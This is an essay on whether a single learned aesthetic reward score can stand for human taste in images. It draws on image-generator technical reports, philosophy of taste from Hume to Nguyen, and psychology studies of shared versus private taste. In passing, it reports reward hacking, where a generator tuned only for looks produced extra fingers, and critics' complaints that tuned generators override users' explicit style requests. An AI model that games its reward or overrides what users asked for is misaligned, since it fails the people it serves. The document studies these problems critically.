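# Whether one learned score can represent human taste in images, and what follows for image generators

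## How image generators came to be trained on a score for beauty

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and then train it further so that people like the results better. For this further training, many developers use a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgements of images. It takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and outputs a single number. When that number represents how appealing the picture looks, it is called an aesthetic score.

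People disagree about whether one such score can represent human taste in pictures, since tastes only partly overlap. A developer who trains an image generator to raise one score for everybody assumes that the differences are small or that ignoring them does little harm, and critics doubt both assumptions.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related designs. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the idea behind both: one process gradually corrupts training pictures into noise, and the model learns a process that runs in the opposite direction. The flow version fits in a few lines, which *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) sets out compactly. Take a training picture x and a frame of pure random noise ε, and blend them:

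xₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·x

At t = 0 the blend is all noise, at t = 1 it is the clean picture, and at t = 0.5 a photograph of a street lies under heavy static. As t grows, the blend travels from noise to picture in a straight line, with constant velocity x − ε. A neural network v receives the blend, the value of t and (in a text-to-image model) the caption, and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts the network to make this error small on average, over a great many pictures, noise frames and values of t:

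‖v(xₜ, t) − (x − ε)‖²

Many pictures could lie under the same static, so the network cannot recover the original. Its best prediction is the average of all the velocities that fit the blend.

To make a picture, the program starts from fresh noise. It gets a velocity from the network, moves a small step in that direction, and repeats until t reaches 1, often after a few dozen steps. Coarse structure, such as the large areas of light and dark, settles early, before fine detail such as the lettering on a shop sign.

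In this procedure, the error shrinks as the network gets better at reproducing its training images, whether or not they are beautiful. Those images are more or less whatever people have put online.

### Why imitation was not enough

An image generator that faithfully imitates the web will also produce product shots, logos and badly lit snapshots. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that most uses of diffusion models have little to do with how probable an image is under the training data, and more to do with a later goal, such as whether people think the image looks good.

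In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) listed the faults they wanted to train out of image generators. The generators miscounted objects, drew malformed limbs and produced harmful content. They also made pictures "deviating from the average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles". Almost anyone who asked for an ordinary hand would call a sixth finger a mistake, but an unusual style is a mistake only if mainstream taste is the standard.

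Meta trained its generator Emu on 1.1 billion images, then gave it a short round of further training on 2,000 images chosen for their excellence (Dai, Hou and colleagues, *Emu*, 2023). Automatic filters, including an aesthetic score, cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000. Generalist annotators cut that to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000. Their guideline for photographs called for vibrant colour and strong contrast and discouraged monochrome images and excessively dim light. People found Emu's images more appealing after the further training than before it in 82.9% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts, and in 91.2% on a set modelled on real users' requests.

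These large margins explain why the practice spread. Dai and colleagues conceded that their selection was "subjective and culturally dependent". They hypothesized that so few pictures were enough because the base model (the generator before this tuning) could already make beautiful images, and the tuning restricted its output to them. On that account, narrowing was the purpose from the start, and the remaining questions are how far to narrow and towards whose taste.

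### Three jobs for one number

A reward model is a faster and cheaper substitute for specialists who pick pictures by hand. Xu and colleagues gathered 136,892 comparisons between pairs of images, covering 8,878 prompts, and trained their model, ImageReward, to give the preferred image in each pair the higher score. They related choices to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that an image is preferred depends on the difference between the two scores. Developers can use such a reward model at three points.

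One use of these scores is to filter training data, which simpler rating predictors did before ImageReward. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on images selected by one such predictor, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, according to Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. *Lens* (2026) discarded every image that scored below 3 on a newer predictor, and separately removed blurry, under-exposed and over-exposed ones, which left about 800 million. *LACON* (2026) calls this the "filter-first paradigm" and proposes keeping the poor images and attaching the scores as labels, so that the generator learns the whole range from bad to good. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues at the company Krea use aesthetic filters only to remove extremely poor images, because a filter can class deliberate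 motion blur as a defect.

Developers also use scores to compare generators. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by eye on 100 prompts from real users, and ImageReward's average scores on such prompts put the six in the same order. On a standard set of captions, ImageReward's rank correlation with the human ranking was lower, at 0.77, but the correlation for FID, an older measure that compares generated images statistically with real ones, was only 0.09. Six generators is a small sample, and the researchers did the ranking themselves. Still, such scores appeal to developers because they roughly track human rankings and take very little computation. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses an aesthetic predictor to check that generators tuned with a new reward model aimed at visual reasoning still make attractive pictures.

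The critics mainly object to using the score as a training signal. This use is called preference fine-tuning, which means training a generator further so that its images score higher or match people's recorded choices. In the method that Liu, He and Li (2026) survey in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores each finished image, and the update makes the above-average images more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers on this line of work since mid-2025. Each training round in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 48 prompts with 24 images each, a total of 1,152 images, for the generators FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4.

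Some developers skip the separate reward model. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes training directly on pairs of images in which annotators had marked a winner and a loser, with the stated aim of matching "human aesthetic preferences". The training formula still contains an implicit reward, so it still relies on a single scale of better and worse. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using both a reward model and direct training on pairs, after fine-tuning on pictures that had to be clear, rich in detail, bright and photorealistic.

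Few developers now rely on an aesthetic score alone. Lee and colleagues train Krea 2 with four rewards, which cover general appeal, prompt-following, legible text, and sound anatomy and structure. They found that a generator tuned only for looks and prompt-following could produce pictures that impressed at first glance but had extra fingers. This is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

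### What it would mean for a score to capture taste

When people say that taste can or cannot be reduced to one score, they may be talking about any of three things: whether the score predicts how much the average viewer likes an image, whether it predicts how much each viewer likes it, or whether a generator ought to maximise it.

Two pictures both fit the prompt "a street at night." One is sharp and saturated, with neon signs reflected in wet asphalt. The other is grainy and nearly black, with one lamp at the far end. In this invented example, ten people rate both pictures from 1 to 10, as follows.

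| | Neon street | Dark street |
|---|---|---|
| Each of seven viewers | 8 | 5 |
| Each of three viewers | 4 | 9 |
| Average of all ten | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Suppose viewers give two pictures average ratings of 6.8 and 6.2, but three in ten prefer the second. A reward model that returns those two scores has predicted the averages perfectly, yet it ranks the pictures in the wrong order for those three. Refining the model can't fix this, because its input is only the picture and the prompt, with no information about the viewer.

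The score works less well as a target. A generator that maximises it produces a neon street every time, and the ten viewers' average satisfaction is 6.8. If each viewer got the picture they preferred, the average would be 8.3. The generator could achieve this without any information about its viewers by showing both pictures and letting people choose. But the score for that pair averages 6.5, lower than for two neon streets, because it rates each image separately and doesn't account for variety.

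The example depends on its invented figures. If nine people preferred neon and one didn't, the gap between the common picture and the personal one would fall from 1.5 points to 0.5, which many developers would accept. Emu's rule against dim light, the exposure filter in *Lens* and Qwen-Image's brightness requirement also put the dark street at a disadvantage before any reward model scores it.

A score can also predict every viewer's taste and still be a poor target. Someone who loves neon may want an ugly street to illustrate a story about fear. A request for an image that deliberately breaks common ideas of beauty is called an anti-aesthetic prompt, and what the user usually likes is the wrong guide to it. A score that doesn't account for personal taste may still serve well where people hardly differ. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the team behind the generator FLUX.1 Krea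 making this distinction. The team says that anatomy and legible text have an objective truth to train towards, while a model tuned on "global" preference is suboptimal for aesthetics.

Accuracy figures don't show which sense a score satisfies. ImageReward picked the same image as the annotators in 65.1% of test comparisons, and Xu and colleagues took those comparisons from annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers. The errors could be spread evenly across people, as they would be if everyone were a little inconsistent, or they could fall repeatedly on the same people. In the example, the score is right 70% of the time and all its errors fall on the same three viewers.

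### The critics' case

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that an average preference exists "merely in a statistical sense" and that a generator may follow it by default. They object when that preference overrides what a user has explicitly asked for. They argue that the training serves an imaginary average person and undermines aesthetic pluralism, the view that several incompatible standards of taste can each be legitimate. Taylor and colleagues likewise object to a "one-size-fits-all measure of aesthetic appeal". The argument rests on four claims that are usually presented together, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

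1. Taste is partly private. People differ in their liking for images in a way that is stable, over and above mood and carelessness. To test this, researchers can have the same people rate the same pictures twice and check whether a person's second ratings follow his or her own first ratings more closely than they follow other people's. If they do not, the case fails here.

2. One number discards the private part. For a score computed from image and prompt alone this is close to a matter of logic, as the night street shows. The open question is how much goes missing, and whether developers throw away more than they have to, for instance by keeping the average of the votes on a picture and dropping the record of how far the voters disagreed.

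3. Optimisation magnifies the loss. A score used only to describe pictures leaves the dark street in existence with a 6.2 beside it. Training against the score can turn a seven-to-three split among viewers into ten neon streets out of ten. Guo and colleagues connect this with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified measure of something rich takes over the decisions that the rich thing used to guide. The test is to give a base model and its tuned version the same prompts, and to see whether variety falls and whether requests for unusual looks fail more often.

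4. Generated styles converge as a result. "A street at night" does not specify a look, so the generator supplies its default style, and the claim is that these defaults are becoming alike across generators because of the scores. Some developers agree about the likeness. Lee and colleagues write that many systems have converged on "a narrow set of default aesthetics", and Krea (2026), announcing the same product, complained that most models tend towards something "polished, safe, and nice". Krea sells its generator on the promise of variety, so it is an interested witness. And even if the likeness is real, it could come from generators learning from the same web pictures, or from one another's output, with the scores adding little.

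## Philosophical arguments for and against a common standard of taste

A developer who ranks pictures by a single number assumes that everyone shares the ranking. The developer also assumes that people can compare any two pictures, that their rankings are consistent, and that purpose and genre do not affect the ranking.

If a single score measures how good pictures are, any two pictures either tie exactly or one is better. Suppose a viewer cannot choose between a Rembrandt self-portrait and a woodblock print of a wave. If the two tie, a slightly crisper impression of the print ought to beat the Rembrandt. Most people would still hesitate, which suggests that the pictures were not equal on a single scale. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, because it can only give the pair nearly equal scores, as it would for two almost identical prints of the wave.

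Consistency means that a viewer who prefers picture A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. A careful viewer can break this rule by preferring whichever of two pictures is better on at least two of colour, composition and mood. If the order is A, B, C for colour, B, C, A for composition and C, A, B for mood, this viewer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of single scores for the three pictures can reproduce those choices.

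A score computed from the picture alone does not account for purpose, since it is the same whether the picture is for a wedding invitation or a horror-film poster. A reward model that also takes the prompt as input can do better, but only if the prompt makes the purpose clear and the training judgements reflect it.

### Whose verdict should set the standard

The Scottish philosopher David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from the view that beauty exists only in the mind of the viewer, so a thousand different reactions to one object are all correct. Hume thought that nobody really believes this when two works differ greatly in quality. He compared ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, as Milton's equal to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

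Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrated delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

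In Hume's story of the wine tasters, a majority vote would have missed the taste of the key in the barrel. He therefore supports a common standard, but not one that averages the votes of whoever is available. The specialists who picked Emu's 2,000 training pictures are closer to the judges he had in mind. He expected such judges to rank each work properly, so he did not object to consistent rankings. He also wanted them to look more than once, because showy, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. An annotator who quickly picks the better of two images records only a first impression.

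Hume admitted that it is hard to say who the true judges are. He answered that whether a person has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He also pointed to works that outlast fashion, such as Homer's, as a check.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste marks class. He asked French people which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. Those with little schooling tended to favour sunsets and first communions, while the highly educated were more willing to accept cabbages or the bark of a tree. In a passage that the philosopher Alexander Nehamas quotes in *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, Bourdieu explains that educational qualifications seem to guarantee "the capacity to adopt the aesthetic disposition" because they go with a bourgeois origin or with the similar way of life that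 long schooling presupposes.

On Bourdieu's account, Hume's practice and delicacy are largely products of a privileged upbringing, and the common standard is the taste of one class, backed by authority. Bourdieu could accept that each class ranks pictures in an orderly way, but he would deny that any one ranking stands above the others. Developers who hire experts satisfy Hume but face Bourdieu's objection, while those who poll a crowd give little weight to the few who, like Hume's wine tasters, notice what others miss. Yet even if schooling explains why someone notices the structure in a photograph of cabbages, that doesn't show the structure is imaginary.

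Hume himself accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Taste also varies with temperament and with the customs of one's period and country. Where neither side is to blame, he wrote, "we seek in vain for a standard". He thought it plainly an error for a critic to approve of one style and condemn all the rest.

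Hume also observed that people readily treat tastes as equal when two works are close in merit, and find the idea absurd only when the works are far apart. This matters for preference fine-tuning, which often compares images that one generator made for the same prompt. If some of them have mangled hands, Hume's standard is easy to apply. Once all of them are competent, the remaining differences are often the kind he thought no standard could decide.

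### What votes and rules cannot prove

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant separated the beautiful from the merely agreeable. The smell of a flower delights one person and gives another a headache, and neither can demand that the other agree. But someone who calls the flower beautiful demands everyone's agreement, as if beauty were a property of the flower.

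Yet Kant thought that nothing could compel that agreement. If a hundred people praise a poem, a dissenter may doubt his own taste, but their praise cannot convince him that he is wrong. Rules cannot convince him either. A diner who likes every ingredient in a dish must still taste it before judging it. Kant concluded that critics cannot state the grounds of such judgements in a "universally applicable formula".

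Later in *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant set out the difficulty as an antinomy, a pair of opposed claims that both seem true. The first is that judgements of taste cannot rest on concepts, because people could then settle them by proof, and the second is that they must rest on concepts, because people would otherwise have no reason to argue about them. He resolved this by arguing that they rest on a concept too indefinite to support a proof.

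Developers train a reward model on people's choices, but Kant denied that the validity of a judgement of beauty could rest on "a collection of votes". He would have classed the model's score as psychology, a record of what has pleased people and a guide to what will please them. He did not object to studying taste that way, but he would have objected to calling a picture beautiful because of its score when nobody has looked at it. He wrote that "All tulips are beautiful" is a generalisation, and that only a person's response to a given tulip is a judgement of taste. Each such judgement concerns a single object, so it provides no scale for comparing two.

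Kant doesn't help the pluralists much either. He allowed people to differ without fault about what is agreeable, but not about what is beautiful. In the night-street example, three of ten viewers preferred the dark picture. If they call it beautiful in Kant's sense, they are claiming that the other seven ought to agree.

Nehamas accepts Kant's view that no rule connects a work's features with its beauty. He writes that obsessive social detail gives Proust's novel its power but makes the Goncourt brothers' diaries boring. This is a problem for any score that gives fixed credit for particular features. VisionReward, one of the reward models that Guo and colleagues discuss, rates an image on dimensions such as lighting, colour and detail, and combines the ratings with a linear regression. The objection applies less to a neural network trained on whole images, because it can learn that grain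 helps one picture and spoils another. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require a rule that anyone can write down.

### How the category changes the picture

In *Aesthetic Properties*, Kendall Walton restates and amends the argument of his 1970 paper "Categories of Art". He argues that people perceive a work in a category, such as painting, etching or music in the style of Brahms. Features that are standard relative to that category help to place the work in it, as flatness does for a painting, and viewers take them for granted. Variable features, such as a painting's colours and shapes, carry much of the work's expression. Contra-standard features, such as a moving part in a painting, tend to exclude a work from the category. The same object can therefore seem to have different aesthetic qualities when people perceive it in different categories.

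Walton illustrated this with an imaginary society that has no painting but makes reliefs called "guernicas". They all share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but differ in how their surfaces bulge from the wall. Picasso's flat canvas looks violent and dynamic to Walton's readers, but he imagined that the other society would find it "cold, stark, lifeless, or serene and restful" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020). Its flatness would stand out to them, and the colour patches would seem insignificant.

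He still held that some readings are better than others, because some categories are correct for a work. The work has the qualities it seems to have when people perceive it in those categories. Four considerations help to decide which categories are correct: how many of the work's features are standard for the category, whether the work is better when seen that way, what the artist intended, and whether the artist's society recognised the category. Some of these are historical facts, so "no examination of the work itself, however thorough" can settle its aesthetic qualities.

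A viewer who takes the dark, grainy street for a phone snapshot sees noise and underexposure, while one who sees it as a still from a film noir expects the grain and darkness and notices where the lamp stands. Walton would therefore reject the assumption that genre makes no difference, and pixels alone may not include enough information to score the image. The words "film noir still" in the prompt would help. But Walton also holds that people learn to perceive works in a category by seeing others of the kind, so annotators who have seen few such films may all make the same mistake, and averaging their votes won't remove it.

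His argument leaves room for consistent rankings within a category but gives less support to ranking film stills against botanical drawings. Hume similarly held that a critic should judge each work by how well it serves its purpose, which is to persuade in the case of eloquence and to instruct in the case of history.

Drawing on Walton, Savcic (2025) argues that images made by AICAN, an art-generating system, lack the extrinsic properties needed to categorise them correctly, so nobody can evaluate them as they would human artworks. This argument may be too strong for images made on request. A user who asks for a film noir image intends a category that society recognises, and intention and social recognition are two of Walton's considerations for categorising a work correctly.

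### Whether people ought to agree

Nehamas also rejects Kant's claim that a judgement of beauty demands everyone's agreement. "No one would want the whole world to like the same things", he writes. On his account, people who find a novel or a picture beautiful are guessing that their lives will be better if they spend more time with it. They also hope for a community around the work, though one much smaller than everybody. Over time, what people choose to love can give them a style of their own.

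Riggle (2022), in *Convergence, Community, and Force in Aesthetic Discourse*, reaches a similar position by studying conversation. Someone who praises a painting is typically inviting others to engage with it, and the exchange can succeed without agreement because its aim is "a kind of harmony of individuality". In later work, Riggle says that people who talk about aesthetic value presuppose that they ought to come to value one another's individuality. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, had already questioned the ideal of a sensibility open to all aesthetic value, because it threatens people's attachments to particular poems, paintings and songs. This is also a problem for Hume's true judge, since someone who admired every work exactly in proportion to its merit might have no favourites.

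Both philosophers deny that everyone should aim at the same ranking of pictures. Their arguments don't require taste to be mostly private, and they allow that a person can rank pictures consistently. If they are right, even a score that predicted average liking perfectly would be a poor goal to set for all pictures, because pursuing it could reduce differences that people value. The case is strongest for art that people live with. Someone who needs a picture for a parking notice isn't developing a personal style and may be happy with whatever most people like.

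### When a measure replaces the value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes two travellers who skipped the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. Value capture, as he defines it, begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being modified.

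His main case is the *US News* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, applicants often weighed schools with different missions, such as research, corporate practice or service to a local community. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. Schools that kept to a distinctive mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and student interest. Most eventually gave it up.

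Nguyen objects that values of this kind fit people badly, because institutions need measures they can apply to everybody in the same way, while people do better when they adjust their values in light of experience. When he took up rock climbing and tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale, he was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead.

Guo and colleagues call reducing aesthetics to a single reward score a classic case of value capture. They argue that the goal shifts from making aesthetic images to making images with high scores, and that users lose autonomy to the reward model. They also worry about "reversed alignment", in which people who keep using a generator come to share the collective preference built into it.

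The concept fits developers best. A team may sincerely want beautiful images and still choose between two versions of its generator by their scores. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which people describe their values as before but use the metric to decide particular cases. The concept fits generators less well because they have no richer values to lose, and "reward hacking" is a more exact term for their case. Most users never see the score, so reversed alignment would have to work through habit. Guo and colleagues tested generators and reward models, not whether people's tastes change. They also rely on the loss-of-autonomy version of the argument, about which Nguyen says he is most undecided.

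### The reply that a score need only be useful

A developer can accept most of these objections and still keep the score, arguing that it only has to help produce pictures that people like better than the ones they would otherwise get, even if it doesn't define beauty.

Nguyen's account gives the reply some support. He says that using a simple measure as a proxy is not value capture, provided that people keep checking it against what they care about and change or drop it when it misleads them. Someone might count steps for a few months and then ask whether they feel any better. The Krea 2 team made a similar kind of correction when it added a separate reward for sound anatomy. A score also requires weaker assumptions if it only has to be useful. For example, a filter that removes only the worst images doesn't need to rank Rembrandt against the wave.

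But Nguyen warns that many cases of value capture begin with harmless proxies. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how much the index oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to raise their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. A developer's warning that a score is only a rough guide may have as little effect.

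Guo and colleagues argue that a generator that overrides an explicit request treats the user's intended look as a mistake. They also argue that generators don't need to do this to please the majority. They report that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can produce both conventionally attractive and deliberately unattractive pictures. If so, ignoring a request for a harsh or blurred picture brings no benefit that could excuse it.

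The argument from usefulness is stronger for prompts that leave the style open, because the generator has to choose some look. Whether a common default is good enough depends on how many people it suits and how badly it serves the rest.

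## How much of their taste people share

Psychologists measure how much people's tastes overlap by asking many people to rate the same pictures and working out what accounts for the differences between the ratings. They distinguish shared taste, the preferences people have in common, from private taste.

### Splitting a rating into parts

The usual model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + picture + person + person × picture + noise

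The picture term is how far a picture's average rating lies above or below the average for all pictures. The person term is how generous someone's ratings are in general. The person × picture term is how much more, or less, this person likes this picture than the earlier terms predict, whenever he or she looks at it. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as mood or inattention. If these terms are independent of one another, their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up:

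V(rating) = V(picture) + V(person) + V(person × picture) + V(noise)

V(picture) measures shared taste and V(person × picture) measures private taste. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) explain in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* that the person term, V(person), is ambiguous. Someone who gives high ratings may enjoy pictures more or may just use the scale differently. Either way, that person's ranking of the pictures stays the same.

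In the night-street example, each of the ten viewers gives the two pictures an average of 6.5, so V(person) is zero. The pictures' averages are 6.8 and 6.2, each 0.3 from 6.5, so V(picture) is 0.09. The remaining variance is 3.36, or 97% of the total.

If each viewer rates each picture only once, we can't tell how much of that 97% is private taste and how much is noise. The three people who gave the dark street a 9 might give it a 5 next week, so raters have to judge the same pictures twice to separate the two.

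The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp condensed the result into a "beholder index", the share of taste that is private. It has two versions, which treat the ambiguous person term differently:

b₁ = V(person × picture) / [V(person × picture) + V(picture)]

b₂ = [V(person × picture) + V(person)] / [V(person × picture) + V(person) + V(picture)]

Both indices run from 0, when all taste is shared, to 1, when all of it is private. Neither includes noise, so a value of 0.5 means that shared and private taste are equally strong, though both could be weak.

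### Faces, landscapes and paintings

*Once more* (Hönekopp, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants rated the attractiveness of the same faces twice, a week apart. Private taste influenced the ratings about as much as shared taste. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov report that shared taste explained about 33% of the variance and private taste explained 26%, or 45% with the person term included.

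Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with abstract art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and did it again a week later. About half of them rated according to their own taste, with these results:

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
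|---|---|---|
| Picture (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Person × picture (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Person (generosity or use of the scale) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index b₁ | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Beholder index b₂ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Small differences between the two sessions make up the rest. Leder and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the indices because they know of no sound way to calculate them, but the gap between paintings and faces is wide.

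The other women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. For faces, the average ratings of the two groups correlated at 0.98, so the women had a very good idea of which faces others find attractive. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64. People apparently find it hard to set aside their own taste in abstract art when judging what others would like, perhaps because people share little of their taste in it.

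*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to five kinds of image. People agreed most about faces and natural landscapes, and much less about artworks and the insides and outsides of buildings. They also agreed more about faces and landscapes in another task, where they pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen instead of rating them (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018).

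Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes because judging them has consequences in daily life, while judging a painting seldom does. Another explanation is that people agree more when an image means similar things to them. Most people have similar associations with a photograph of a beach, but Leder and colleagues write that a Jackson Pollock painting might remind one viewer of an untidy desk and another of an untidy lifestyle.

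*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed ratings from 1,547 Australian twins and found a similar contrast. Differences between people, including differences in their average ratings, accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. This split of the variance used only one twin from each pair.

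The contrast between nature and art is less clear for video. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (2019) reports that viewers agreed little about video clips, and that their overall ratings agreed no more for landscapes than for dance. Viewers may have treated both as works of art. But in *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026), models predicted from visual features alone how beautiful viewers would find a film from moment to moment. These models carried over from one viewer to another better for *Home*, which consists of nature footage, than for the painted film *Loving Vincent*.

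For image generators, these results suggest that a single score represents people's taste better for a portrait or a mountain view than for an abstract print. Style may be the hardest thing to score, because abstract paintings, as Leder and colleagues point out, differ only in style. Style is also much of what distinguishes two competent pictures of the same subject.

### Reliable averages and unpredictable individuals

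Hönekopp blamed the belief that people largely share one standard of facial beauty on researchers misreading Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is high when the average rating from one group of people would closely match the average from another group of the same size. It rises with the number of raters, so it can be high even if any two of them agree only slightly. In Leder and colleagues' study, alpha for abstract paintings was 0.92, although two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2.

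The Spearman–Brown formula explains how both figures can be right. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r on average, the reliability of the mean of n people's ratings is

R = n·r / [1 + (n − 1)·r]

With r = 0.2 and 47 raters, about the size of each of Leder and colleagues' groups, R is 0.92. With r = 0.40 and 60 raters, R is about 0.98. Averaging the ratings mostly cancels private tastes and noise, which vary from person to person, and preserves the taste people share.

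That reliability is a poor guide to how well the average predicts one person's ratings. A correlation of 0.40 between people means that shared taste makes up 40% of the variance in each person's ratings, leaving aside how generously each person rates overall, which does not affect correlations. The average over an unlimited number of raters would reflect only shared taste. Its correlation with one person's ratings would be the square root of that share, √0.40 or about 0.63, which is the highest correlation that adding raters can achieve.

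If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 means that a score that perfectly matches the average rating will pick the picture a typical person rates higher in about 72% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So a reward model could predict average ratings almost perfectly and still be wrong about which picture that person prefers in more than a quarter of pairs.

The figure of 0.40 comes from ratings collected by Brielmann and Pelli (2019) for *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*. They asked 757 Americans how much beauty they felt from everyday photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each person rated 225 of the 900 photographs. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.40 on average, but when the researchers repeatedly split the raters into random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. The photographs' average ratings explained 36% of the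 variance in single ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, close to the theoretical ceiling.

Brielmann and Pelli concluded that private taste explains three times as much of the variance in ratings as shared taste. To separate private taste from noise, they had another 59 people rate 45 photographs twice. The squared correlation between a person's two sets of ratings averaged 0.77. In the main study, the squared correlation between different people's ratings averaged 0.19. They therefore attributed 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to noise.

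Squaring the correlation between two people's ratings understates how much taste they share. The square measures how well one person's ratings predict the other's, and both sets of ratings also contain private taste and noise. The unsquared correlation is already the shared fraction. With it, the same data give roughly 40% shared taste, 47% private taste and 13% noise, so private taste is only slightly larger than shared taste. This shared portion is also much closer to the 36% that the photographs' average ratings explain.

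The same correction helps reconcile other results. Brielmann and Pelli quote Vessel and colleagues' estimates that shared taste accounts for 33% of repeatable variation for landscapes and 8% for art, and they describe the same squaring method. The square roots are about 57% and 28%. The figure for art is close to the 26% that Leder and colleagues' index implies for abstract paintings.

### Pictures that divide people

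An average rating can also hide how much people disagree about a picture. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, asked volunteers for pictures whose beauty people would dispute and pictures whose beauty they would agree on. From these they chose two sets of four, all with average ratings between 3.5 and 4 out of 7. In one set (a bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef), ratings clustered at the low and high ends, though less clearly for the reef. In the other (a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house), most ratings were in the middle.

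A score that predicted the averages would treat all eight pictures as about equally good. But the bull terrier would delight some viewers and put off others, while the bookshop would leave most mildly content. Pombo and colleagues used 25 raters for each set and looked for extreme cases, so their experiment doesn't show how common such pictures are.

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) studied disagreement on a larger scale, using ten public datasets and about 20,000 raters, to find out whether people value the same qualities to different degrees or whether some prefer the opposite. If two people both like figurative paintings, one strongly and one mildly, their average preference is at least in the right direction for both. If the second person prefers abstract paintings, the average is misleading for that person.

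Higashi found no statistical evidence of such reversals for faces. In one dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and nobody's overall preferences were opposite to the majority's. But 553 people who rated works from a collection of 11,723 artworks differed mainly in how much they liked abstract art compared with figurative art. On average they preferred figurative works, but 28% leaned towards abstract ones. In a dataset of photographs, most of the 175 raters preferred landscapes and architecture, while 29% leaned towards still lifes and close-ups.

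Preferences for abstract and figurative art varied continuously, with most people near the middle, rather than splitting into separate groups. Only 9.6% of the art raters had preferences that ran against the majority's overall.

Demographic categories did little to predict individual preferences. For the artworks, a person's age, sex and declared interest in art had little connection with the preferences Higashi inferred from their ratings. Brielmann and Pelli found that men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94 across the 900 photographs. The main exception was pictures of nude couples, which women found more beautiful. Neither study directly compared people from different classes, so neither settles Bourdieu's claim about class. But separate scores for men and women would capture very little of the private taste in these data.

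### How the choice of pictures changes the answer

The split between shared and private taste depends heavily on which pictures people rate. If the night-street example included a third picture, a smeared mess that all ten viewers rated 1, shared taste would account for 75% of the variance instead of 3%. The share would rise because the viewers agree about the new picture, even though nobody's taste has changed.

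The same effect appears in real data. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) found that the shared part of people's judgements was larger when the set of faces was more diverse. Leder and colleagues chose paintings and faces that differed widely in appeal, because a uniform set can exaggerate private taste. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) reports that most image aesthetics databases contain too many beautiful pictures, which narrows the range of ratings.

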